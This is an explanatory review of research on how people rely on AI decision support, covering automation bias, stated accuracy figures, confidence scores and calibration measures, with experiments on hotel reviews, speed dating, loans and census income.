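# Calibration and human reliance on AI: the case for testing decision support with its users before deployment

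## The case for studying users before deployment

Decision support is the use of a computer model to advise a person who makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has marked, a judge sees a risk score before setting bail, or a moderator sees a warning beside a post. Developers usually judge such a model by how often it is right on held-out data, which are labelled cases kept out of training. According to *RISED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating clinical models, these tests are still the dominant evidence before deployment. Researchers who study how people work with automation object that the tests leave out the person's decision, which determines the outcome. They argue that developers should watch people use a model before anyone depends on it.

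### One decision with a model's help

In a small experiment, Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Real guests had posted the genuine reviews on TripAdvisor, and paid writers had made up the deceptive ones. One example praises a Chicago hotel for its clean rooms, its pool and the short walk to Millennium Park.

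The model, a simple classifier that weighs the words in the text, predicts "genuine". The screen shows this prediction above the review, with a statement that the machine is approximately 87% accurate. The participant reads the review, perhaps looking for a detail that only a guest would know, and decides by clicking one of two buttons. The participant earns five cents for the decision, or seven if it is correct.

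Lai and Tan measured the model's 87% accuracy before any participant took part. They trained the model on 80% of their 1,600 reviews and tested it on the remaining 320, so the figure measures only how often its predictions matched the true labels. On a working review site, harm or benefit would come from the moderator's decision, such as deleting an honest guest's complaint or leaving a fake one up for travellers to read. A wrong prediction would do damage only if the moderator followed it. Moderators could also do damage by overriding correct predictions, which testing the model alone would not detect.

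A formula makes the gap exact. Write *a* for the model's accuracy, *c* for the share of its correct predictions that the person follows, and *w* for the share of its wrong predictions that the person follows. If only two answers are possible, anyone who overrides a wrong prediction lands on the right answer, so the accuracy of the final decisions, called team accuracy, is

*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

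The held-out test measures *a* but not *c* or *w*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right on 87 reviews out of 100. One moderator follows 87 of its predictions but can't tell which are right. About 76 of those she follows are right and 11 are wrong, and she ends with 78 correct decisions. Her colleague also follows 87, but 83 of his are right and 4 are wrong, and he ends with 92 correct decisions. They used the same model and followed it equally often, but she did worse than the model would have done alone, and he did better.

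### Accuracy, calibration, trust and reliance

Accuracy measures how often a model is right across a whole set of cases. Many models also give a confidence score for each case, which is the stated probability that the prediction is correct. A model is well calibrated if these scores match the results, so that about 70% of the predictions with a score of 70% turn out correct. A model that is right 87% of the time but shows 99% confidence on every case is accurate but badly calibrated. Good calibration doesn't make a model useful either, since one that predicts coin tosses and always shows 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but does no better than chance.

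On the person's side, the standard vocabulary comes from human-factors research, the study of people working with machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a human or automated agent will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, which in decision support means following the model's recommendation. It shows most clearly where the person would otherwise have decided differently. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what people do. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. A person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Their review concludes that questionnaires about trust do not measure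 whether people rely on a model in the right cases. Researchers use these words loosely. Lai and Tan, for instance, use "trust" for the percentage of predictions that participants followed, which is reliance.

The term "calibration" is used loosely, because Lee and See apply it to people. They define it as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Much later work follows them, and a title such as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) refers to the user's behaviour, not the model's probabilities. Either property can exist without the other. A hurried clinician may ignore excellent confidence scores, and an experienced one may have learned to discount scores that are always too high. A statistician can check the model's calibration on held-out data without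 involving users, but finding out how users respond requires observing them. It is simplest to use "calibration" for the model and "appropriate reliance" for the person.

Raees and Papangelis report that most studies define appropriate reliance as following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Over-reliance then means accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Studies that use these definitions judge people with hindsight. Decision theorists prefer to ask which pattern of reliance gives the best expected result with the information available at the time. By that standard, following a recommendation that turns out to be wrong can be sensible.

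Neither definition requires people to follow a model at a rate equal to its accuracy. The first moderator followed 87% of the predictions of a model that was 87% accurate, and lost nine correct decisions as a result. She lacked what Lee and See call resolution, the ability to tell when a system is more or less capable.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Concern about how people use automation predates current AI. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classified the failures they saw in cockpits and control rooms as misuse, disuse or abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of a system that could have helped, and is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever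 tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley also observed that most writing on automation focused on technical issues.

Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

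Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant search and thought. The bias leads to omission errors, when someone misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it, and commission errors, when someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid.

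Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA, using 80 undergraduates at a simplified flight simulator. Participants tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and responded to 100 events over eight trials. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. On six events the aid stayed silent. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On another six events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed it an average of 3.92 times.

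Yet the aid helped overall. Participants who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. But it also introduced errors that were very rare without it, which matters a good deal if the missed events are the serious ones. Skitka's participants underrated the aid, estimating that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it even when an accurate gauge contradicted it, so their stated opinion would have been a poor guide to their behavior. The participants were students doing several tasks at once, not pilots, and the effect may not be the same size in a cockpit.

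Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People reject an algorithm's advice, sometimes after seeing evidence that it outperforms them, and so discard correct predictions. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and describes automation bias as often the more dangerous. Aversion is not universal, since people in other experiments preferred an algorithm's advice to a human's.

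These labels describe patterns of behaviour, not their causes. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several different mechanisms produce behaviour that looks over-reliant. An organisation that attributes every such error to misplaced trust will respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the mechanisms.

### The argument and its steps

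Lai and Tan write that researchers need a better empirical understanding of how people interact with predictions and explanations "before using these machine learning models in the loop of human decision making". Others have since put the conclusion the same way. The argument for it has several steps, which do not all have the same kind of support.

When a system makes a recommendation and a person decides, the outcome depends on what the person does with the recommendation. The case for studying users starts here. No experiment is needed to establish this point, because it holds wherever the person is free to disagree, and the formula above only restates it.

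A test without users measures neither *c* nor *w*, so a model's metrics do not directly show how people will rely on it. A designer who knows *a* could still work out the rest if people responded to accuracy in some regular way. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the evidence is discouraging. Skitka's participants underestimated their aid and over-relied on it in the same session. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that checks prescriptions, notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, which leaves clinicians less able to catch the software's failures. A higher *a* can therefore bring a higher *w*. A better model may still lead to better decisions overall, but its accuracy figure will not show how much of the gain remains once people use it.

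The case for studying users before deployment rests mostly on an empirical claim that the way a system presents its advice affects people's reliance on it in ways designers do not foresee. Lai and Tan were surprised to find that people followed predictions more often when the screen stated any accuracy at all, even 50%, than when it stated none. Parasuraman and Riley had already warned that large differences between individuals, and interactions among trust, workload and risk, make the use of automation hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that the same kind of support helps in some tasks and not in others.

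Designers have to test decision support with users today because researchers don't understand reliance well enough to predict it from a description of the task and the screen. The case for testing would weaken as that understanding improved, and if it became good enough, designers could calculate reliance instead of testing for it.

The last step, that the study must come before deployment, is a recommendation that facts about reliance do not establish alone. It also depends on two assumptions: that the harm from bad decisions would outweigh the expense of the study and the delay, and that people behave in a study much as they do at work. The second is shakier, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The alternative is to deploy first and learn from the results, which exposes patients, defendants or customers to the early mistakes.

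*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies assign to them. It proposes that government agencies be required to show empirical support for any form of human oversight they use to justify an algorithm. Without that evidence, the paper argues, human oversight provides false security and makes the overseer easy to blame.

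### Rival positions

A rival position is that the person should not decide at all where the model is better. There is some evidence for this. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a study of automated threat detection, notes that people with an aid typically score between the person alone and the aid alone. If only accuracy mattered, it would often be better to leave the person out. Lai and Tan answer that law and ethics rule out full automation in many of these tasks. They cite the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which held that judges must learn the limits of risk assessment tools. The court also held that a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, should not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long.

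The other rival position is that good metrics, honestly reported, are enough, because a competent user who knows how accurate a model is can decide how far to follow it. American practice with medical software often comes close to this. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a systematic review, examined devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised up to June 2024. Of the 717 radiology devices with submission documents, 56 (8%) had been tested with a human in the loop. For the rest, the case for safe use relies on how radiologists will interpret the reported figures. Experiments can test how people respond to a stated accuracy.

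## What a stated accuracy figure does to users

A developer who prints "87% accurate" beside a prediction presumably expects users to follow that model more than one marked 60%, and to ignore one marked 50%, which is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Three groups of researchers have tested versions of this expectation, using hotel reviews, speed dates and loan applications. Their results conflict on whether a modest figure changes behaviour at all, but none of the groups found that people adjusted their reliance in proportion to the stated accuracy.

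### Hotel reviews

Lai and Tan tested several versions of their hotel-review screen, each with 80 people who judged 20 reviews apiece. People who saw only the review were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who also saw the model's prediction, with no indication of its accuracy, were right 61.9% of the time. With the sentence about 87% accuracy added, the figure was 74.6%. The model made the same predictions in both versions, so the sentence accounted for the increase of almost 13 points. Even so, participants scored well below the 87% they would have reached by always following the model.

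Showing a heatmap instead of the accuracy figure worked nearly as well. The heatmap shaded in blue the ten words that counted most in the model's calculation, with darker shades for words that counted more. Participants scored 72.5% and followed 78.7% of the predictions. Lai and Tan then shaded the same number of words at random. This random heatmap contained no information about the model's reasons, yet participants followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly more than when they saw the prediction alone. The real heatmap had a larger effect than the random one, so the choice of words mattered, but part of its effect came simply from having more on the screen.

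Participants with the heatmap did better mainly because they followed the model more and the model was usually right; little of the gain came from good judgement. They scored 72.5% and followed 78.7% of the predictions from a model that is right 87% of the time. The formula for team accuracy then implies that they followed about 79% of the correct predictions and about 74% of the wrong ones. In all five versions that Lai and Tan checked, people followed correct predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for the version with the accuracy statement and, oddly, the one with the random heatmap.

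Lai and Tan also showed people false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% or 50% for the same model. Reliance fell slightly as the stated figure fell, but even at 50% it was higher than when no figure was shown. People shown the 50% figure also scored better than those shown none, because the model was in fact right 87% of the time. Another group saw the 50% figure followed by the words "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". Their reliance was about 10% lower and their own accuracy about 7% lower than with the 50% figure alone, and neither differed significantly from the results without a figure.

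Following a model marked 50% accurate was not necessarily a mistake, since on average participants could only guess which reviews were fake and so lost nothing by relying on it. But they followed the model more when they saw this figure than when they saw no figure at all, which is hard to defend. Lai and Tan connect this with research on numeracy, which finds that ordinary people and even doctors struggle to act on numbers. The frequency wording supports that reading, since it gave no new information. The random heatmap suggests a cruder explanation, that any official-looking detail makes a prediction more persuasive.

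### Speed dating

The largest of these studies is *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). Participants recruited online used records of real speed dates to predict whether one dater would want to see the other again. They saw basic facts about the pair, what that dater valued in a partner, and how the dater had rated the other person on traits such as attractiveness and sincerity. They made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own.

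In the first experiment, 1,994 people went through 40 such dates. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier daters. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers built four models with those accuracies on held-out data and chose dates on which all four made identical predictions. Any difference in behaviour between the groups therefore came from the stated accuracy.

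Yin and colleagues measured how often people's final answers matched the model's (the agreement fraction) and how often people switched to the model's answer when they had first disagreed with it (the switch fraction). The switch fraction is the better evidence of reliance.

Over the first 20 dates, people followed models with higher stated accuracy more. The stated figure accounted for about 4% of the variation between participants in agreement (η² = 0.036) and about 6% in switching (η² = 0.061). People split into two groups, those who read 90% or 95% and those who read 60%, 70% or nothing, with almost no significant differences within either group. Half of the participants earned ten cents for every correct answer on top of a flat $1.50, but this made no detectable difference.

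After 20 dates, a screen showed each participant their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% by design. Over the next 20 dates, the effect of the stated figure shrank to 0.007 for agreement and 0.014 for switching. The effect was still statistically significant, but only a wider gap between stated figures now produced a difference in behavior. People who had read 70% no longer behaved differently from people who had read 95%.

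Two further experiments varied what people saw of the model's performance. In one, 757 people read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%, and halfway through learned that it had been right on either 55% or 100% of the cases so far. The stated figure still affected reliance after a perfect run, but had no detectable effect after a run of 55%. In the other experiment, 1,042 people read a stated accuracy of either 50% or 90% and learned of an observed accuracy of 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone then saw the same predictions for the remaining dates. The higher the observed accuracy, the more people followed the model, whichever figure they had read at the start. The stated figure kept some influence in this experiment even after a poor run, probably because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

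### What people learn from watching the model

Earlier research on algorithm aversion suggests that seeing a model's errors discourages people from relying on it. Yin and colleagues cite studies by Dzindolet and by Dietvorst that found this effect, and factory simulations by Yu in which failures affected trust more than successes did.

But in their own first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the feedback screen in all ten groups, including those who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then learned that it had been right only 80% of the time. If people had been comparing the model with its advertised figure, agreement in those groups should have fallen.

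Participants seem to have compared the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 had matched or beaten the model over the first 20 dates, and the others saw on screen that they had done worse. To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues picked out 176 people who had scored above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed accuracy. The model should have disappointed these people if they compared themselves with the stated figure, and impressed them if they compared themselves with its actual performance. On average they relied on it more afterwards, although the increase was not significant in every group. The explanation has limits, because when a model with a stated accuracy of 90% was right only 55% of the time, people who had scored even lower did not switch to it more often. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so its results are tentative.

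Irlenbusch (2026), a survey in *Human Trust in AI* of experiments in economics, likewise concludes that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion. The form of the feedback may explain some of the disagreement. People who see the model make an error on a single case have a reason to doubt it, while people who see its score beside their own are reminded that they make errors too, usually more than the model does.

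Whether people were right to let 20 cases outweigh the stated figure depends on where those cases came from. If they came from the same population as the held-out data, they carry very little information. A model that is truly 80% accurate will get 13 to 19 out of 20 right about 96% of the time, so its observed accuracy can easily be 65% or 95%. Yin and colleagues had tested their models on 500 daters. Someone who pooled those 500 results with 16 correct answers out of 20 would lower an estimate of 90% only to 89.6%.

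If the new cases differ from the old ones, the user's own experience may be the only evidence that applies. A hospital that buys a model tested elsewhere is in that position. Yin and colleagues make both points, and they ask designers to tell users how uncertain a score is when it is based on a few cases. Their participants could not tell whether the new cases differed from the old ones.

### Loan applications

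He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, suspected that people under-rely on accurate models because they don't properly understand percentages. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, each described by twelve facts, such as income, credit history and the amount requested. Participants decided alone, then saw the system's choice and decided again. One group saw only the choice. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with an analogy comparing the system's accuracy to the reliability of a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains, or the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid.

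The figure had no significant effect on agreement, switching or any other measure of reliance, with or without a comparison. People who saw no figure got 54% of the applications right, and people who saw the 75% figure got 55%. Those who also read a comparison did worse, at 48%. In a follow-up, 248 people worked through all three comparisons. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains, but relied on the system to the same degree whichever comparison they had just read.

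He and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding the percentage was not the problem. Their preferred explanation is that people overrated their own skill at judging loans. This is plausible, because in a pilot 20 people working without advice got only 43% right, and in the speed-dating study people relied on the model more after seeing their own scores. But the loan study did not record how well participants thought they were doing, so the explanation remains a guess, as He and colleagues partly acknowledge.

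Ignoring good advice accounts for only about half of the mistakes in the loan study. The rest came from agreeing with the system when it was wrong. The system was right on seven applications out of ten and participants averaged 52%, so they agreed with roughly 65% of its correct choices and 80% of its wrong ones. Bad advice was not necessarily more persuasive. On the hard applications people were usually wrong to begin with, and with only two options, a person who is wrong automatically agrees with a system that is also wrong. Stating a higher accuracy would not prevent these mistakes, because the person sees no disagreement and has no reason to look again.

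### Why the results differ

A modest figure raised reliance in the first study and did nothing measurable in the other two.

| | Lai and Tan | Yin and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Spot fake hotel reviews | Predict interest in a second date | Approve or reject loans |
| When people decide | Once, with the prediction in view | Before and after seeing the prediction | Before and after seeing the prediction |
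| Figures tested | 50%, 60%, 70%, 87% | 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 75% |
| Compared with no figure | All raised reliance | Only 90% and 95% raised it | No significant effect |

One likely reason is that Lai and Tan's participants saw the prediction before committing to an answer. In the other two experiments, people had already answered, so following the model meant admitting a mistake. A weak cue such as "60% accurate" might sway someone who is undecided but not someone who has just chosen.

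The tasks also differ in how good people think they are at them. Few would claim to be good at spotting fake reviews, and in Lai and Tan's exit survey 40% of participants underestimated their own score while only 18% overestimated it. Most people have opinions about who is attracted to whom, and may feel able to tell a good borrower from a bad one. Someone who thinks they are right about 75% of the time would see no reason to take advice from a model that is right 70% of the time.

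The two experiments also worded the figure differently. Lai and Tan wrote only that the machine "has an accuracy of approximately" some percentage. Yin and colleagues also explained that the predictions had been correct for that share of the daters in an earlier data set. This is close to the "5 out of 10" explanation that removed the effect of a low figure in the hotel study. If spelling out the number helps people see that 60% is unimpressive, the two experiments agree better than they appear to. Wording can't explain the loan result, though, because He and colleagues gave one group a bare percentage and still found no effect.

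That null result is also weaker evidence than it seems. He and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a moderate effect (Cohen's *f* = 0.25). Converted to the same scale, the effects that Yin and colleagues found before feedback were about 0.19 for agreement and 0.25 for switching, and they were comparing figures as high as 95%. With groups of about 90, He and colleagues could have missed a small effect of a 75% figure. They deliberately avoided higher figures so that following the system would still carry some risk, and they reconcile their result with the speed-dating study by noting that Yin and colleagues also found no increase in the range that includes 75%.

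No one has yet varied these features one at a time. We would learn more from an experiment that crossed the two wordings with the two orders of events on a single task than from another study of a new task. Until then, the safest reading is that figures of 90% and above increase reliance, and the effect of lower figures depends on the setting. The increase was small even at 90% and 95%. Final agreement with the model rose from about 75% without a figure to about 80%, according to He and colleagues' reading of the speed-dating charts.

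### Why a large difference in accuracy might feel small

Research on gambling offers one account of this flat response. In prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's description of how people choose under risk, people do not treat a probability *p* at face value. They act as if it had a different weight, given by a probability weighting function:

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how strong the distortion is. At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gambles with prizes.

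If people read accuracy figures as they read the odds of a gamble, they would treat a model with a stated accuracy of 90% as if it were right about 71% of the time. The lower figure is 0.9^0.61 / (0.9^0.61 + 0.1^0.61)^(1/0.61), or 0.71. The same calculation turns 60% into 47% and 70% into 53%, but it raises low probabilities, turning 10% into 19%.

This would explain why people follow very accurate models less than they should, and why 60% and 70% look alike to them. It cannot explain why Lai and Tan's participants responded differently to "50%" and "5 out of 10", because the function's only input is the probability, which is the same in both. The function also gives no weight for a missing figure, because that depends on what people assume about a model when no one has told them how good it is. The value of 0.61 comes from gambles with known odds, and may not carry over to advice about hotel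 reviews or loans.

### Judging a model without being told the score

In many jobs the user never learns whether a given decision was right. A loan officer, for example, doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Lu and Yin (2021) studied how people judge a model when they get little feedback on its performance. According to a summary by He and colleagues, people's trust in the model and reliance on it depended heavily on how often it agreed with them on the cases they felt sure about.

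This rule makes sense only for people whose confidence is well founded. Suppose a moderator feels certain about ten reviews but is right about only six. She would mark down a perfect model for contradicting her on the other four, while a worse model that shared her mistakes would look flawless to her. As a result, the people who most need help would be the least likely to accept it.

*Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) proposes that a related source of error is performance anthropomorphism, in which people predict how an AI system will do by using the assumptions they apply to other people. They treat each success or failure as evidence of a general ability that carries over to every task in the area, and they expect the system to find difficult what humans find difficult. If so, a user who watches a model fail on an easy case will expect it to fail on the hard ones too. This reasoning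 works for a trainee, but a model may fail on an easy case for reasons unrelated to the hard ones.

A stated accuracy figure could correct both mistakes by giving users a score that doesn't depend on their own opinions, which is a good reason to state one. But it would have to outweigh the impressions users form case by case, and the speed-dating results suggest that it influences them less once they have other information to judge by.

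Confidence scores shown alongside a stated accuracy figure can weaken its effect. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's confidence in its predictions changes both how accurate people believe it to be and how willing they are to follow it. A developer who honestly states 80% accuracy but then shows 99% confidence on most cases can therefore expect users to overestimate the model's accuracy.

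### One average or several

Most models are more accurate on some kinds of cases than on others, which an average doesn't show. A user who knew which kinds could follow the model where it is more accurate and take more care elsewhere. Behzad and colleagues tested this with 272 people who had to guess whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year. The model that gave the advice was 80% accurate.

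The researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict when the main model would be wrong. It was a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups using a series of questions about them. For each group, they calculated how often the main model had been right and showed some participants that figure as the AI's accuracy for similar individuals, next to the overall 80%. Other participants saw the prediction alone, after an explanation of the 80% average, or with a confidence score. A control group had no model. Everyone did ten practice cases and then 40 for a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

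Behzad and colleagues report that people made better decisions with any information about the model's performance than with none. Both the confidence score and the accuracy for similar cases helped people tell when to follow the model. The accuracy for similar cases seemed slightly better at this, but the experiment can't show how large the advantage would be in ordinary use. The decision tree was right only 66% of the time about whether the main model would err. The researchers also chose the cases so that half of the model's errors came with a reassuringly high figure, which made the test demanding. The accuracy for a group is still an average, though over fewer people, so it can be high even when the model errs.

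Because participants got immediate feedback on each of the 50 cases, even those who started without an accuracy figure could have formed a fair idea of how good the model was. Users who never see outcomes might gain more from accuracy figures for each type of case, because they have no other way to find out where the model is weak. They would also be unable to tell if the figures were out of date.

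### What to tell users

Developers have good reason to state a model's accuracy. Without a figure, people judge the model by how often it agrees with them, and in the hotel study, the version of the screen that truthfully stated 87% accuracy brought the largest improvement. Writing "correct in 87 out of 100 cases" takes no extra work, and Lai and Tan's results suggest that people take a frequency more literally than a percentage. Yin and colleagues recommend describing the data behind the figure, so that users can judge whether it applies to their own cases. They also suggest having people make some predictions themselves first, since it is hard to judge a model's 80% without knowing that you would score 60%.

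Accuracy may not be the figure that users care about most. Yin and colleagues cite a survey by Kay in which people considering hypothetical applications generally cared more about recall, the share of real events that a system catches, than about precision, the share of its alarms that are real. The strength of this preference depended on the application. A single accuracy figure does not show recall and precision separately. For example, a fraud detector that misses half of all fraud can still be 99% accurate if fraud is rare.

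Users who fully understand a model's average accuracy can use it to judge whether the model is generally better than they are. If it is, and they know nothing else, their best policy is to follow it every time. But they can't use the average to pick out the wrong predictions, because it is the same for every case. For that, they need knowledge the model lacks or some sign from the model that a particular prediction is doubtful.

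## Confidence scores for single cases

A confidence score can differ from one case to the next, unlike an average accuracy figure. If a moderator sees 98% beside one prediction and 55% beside another, she can save her effort for the second. In principle, she could also compare each score with her own chance of being right and follow the model whenever its score is higher. That plan depends first on whether predictions scored at 55% are correct about 55% of the time.

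### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*,

P(prediction is correct | confidence score = *p*) = *p*.

Nobody can check this exactly, because a particular score such as 83.2% may occur only once in the held-out data. Developers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar scores and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

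ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here *N* is the total number of predictions, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, confₘ is their average score, and accₘ is the share of them that are correct. The table shows the calculation for 100 predictions, using invented numbers.

| Scores in bin | Predictions | Average score | Correct | Gap (points) | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 12 (60%) | 5 | 1.0 |
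| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 21 (70%) | 5 | 1.5 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 43 (86%) | 10 | 5.0 |

The last column adds up to 7.5 percentage points, an ECE of 0.075. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the total doesn't show that this model is underconfident in the first row and overconfident in the other two. The ECE can also understate the true error, since opposite errors inside one bin cancel out.

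A model that is right 80% of the time and shows 80% confidence on every case has a perfect ECE of 0, because all its predictions fall into one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy. Its users learn nothing from the score beyond the model's average accuracy.

This model lacks discrimination, the ability to give correct predictions higher scores than wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure it with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The model that always shows 80% gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The model in the table gets about 0.65 if all scores within a bin count as equal, so it would be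 more useful for deciding which predictions to doubt, despite its worse calibration.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration in a way that explains how this can happen. A calibrated score is the average result for some group of cases. If the group contains every case, every case gets the same score. As the groups get smaller, the scores become more informative, until each case has its own true probability. Models at both extremes are calibrated, and the ECE does not distinguish between them.

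### Better reliance without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether people use well-calibrated scores sensibly and whether their decisions improve. In the study, 72 people recruited online guessed whether someone in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, each with a number showing how many people in ten with that characteristic earned more than that amount. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 more, gaining five cents for a correct answer and losing two for a wrong one.

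On each case, participants made their own guess, saw some information from the model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. Half of them saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was correct on similar individuals. Some participants saw the model's prediction before choosing, and others didn't. Some were also told that they knew the person's marital status and the model didn't. Combining these three differences gave eight versions of the experiment, with nine people in each.

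Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. Participants therefore saw far more low-confidence cases than they would in ordinary use, and the model's accuracy fell from 84% on its test data to 75%. People working alone were not far behind, at 65%.

The scores changed behaviour in the intended way. Without scores, people switched to the model at about the same rate whether it was confident or not. With scores, they followed it more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to follow it slightly less when its confidence was below 60%. The scores had this effect even when people couldn't see the model's prediction. Yet their final decisions were not detectably more accurate.

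Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for people and the model. When the model's confidence was high, people had usually reached the same answer already, so the score could help them correct few mistakes. They did worse than the model on low-confidence cases too, so relying on their own judgement there didn't help. Since the model was more accurate on average in all five bands, someone who had only the score to guide them would have done best by always following the model. The marital status fact did not change this, perhaps because it added so little, as the model was still 83% accurate without it.

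The study had only 36 people who saw scores and 36 who did not, so it could have missed a modest improvement. But a score can show that a prediction is doubtful without supplying a better answer, so its value depends on what the user knows.

### When a calibrated score misleads

Confidence scores can most benefit users who have information the model lacks. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that even calibrated scores can fail to help these users decide well. Their proof covers decisions with two options, and its score is the probability of an outcome, such as a patient benefiting from a treatment, rather than the probability that a prediction is correct. The two are easy to convert for a yes-or-no prediction, since a 30% chance of benefit is 70% confidence in "no benefit".

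Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez begin by assuming that users follow a monotone decision policy. Under such a policy, if a doctor would treat a patient at a certain level of her own confidence and a certain score from the model, she would also treat if either were higher and everything else were the same. This assumption is modest, since it is hard to imagine a sensible user doing otherwise.

An invented example shows how such a doctor can go wrong. Because the treatment has side effects, she should treat only patients whose chance of benefit is above 35%. She forms her own view before seeing the score.

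| Model's score | Doctor's own view | Patients | Patients who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Doubtful | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| 60% | Doubtful | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| 60% | Hopeful | 50 | 45 (90%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 40% would benefit, and 60 of the 100 with a score of 60%. The doctor's judgement is also sound, since her hopeful cases do better than her doubtful ones. But among the patients she doubts, those with the higher score do worse. The best policy for this group is to treat those who score 40% and not those who score 60%, but no sensible doctor would adopt it. If she treats those who score 40%, she will also treat those who score 60%, and 50 people will get a treatment they should not have.

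This can happen when her doubts have different sources. She may worry about the patients who score 40% because of test results the model has already counted, and about those who score 60% because she knows they often forget their tablets, which is not in the data. The score averages over forgetful and reliable patients, and she can't tell from it how much of her knowledge it already includes.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations of this kind. They can arise even when the score is the true probability given all the data the model has, so more training data would not remove them. The proof does not establish how often they occur.

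Their remedy is a property they call human-alignment. The score is aligned with the user's confidence if the true probability of the outcome never falls when both rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same. The example violates this because the probability falls from 40% to 30% among the doubtful patients. If there are no violations, some monotone policy is optimal. If the violations are small, the best monotone policy falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to their size.

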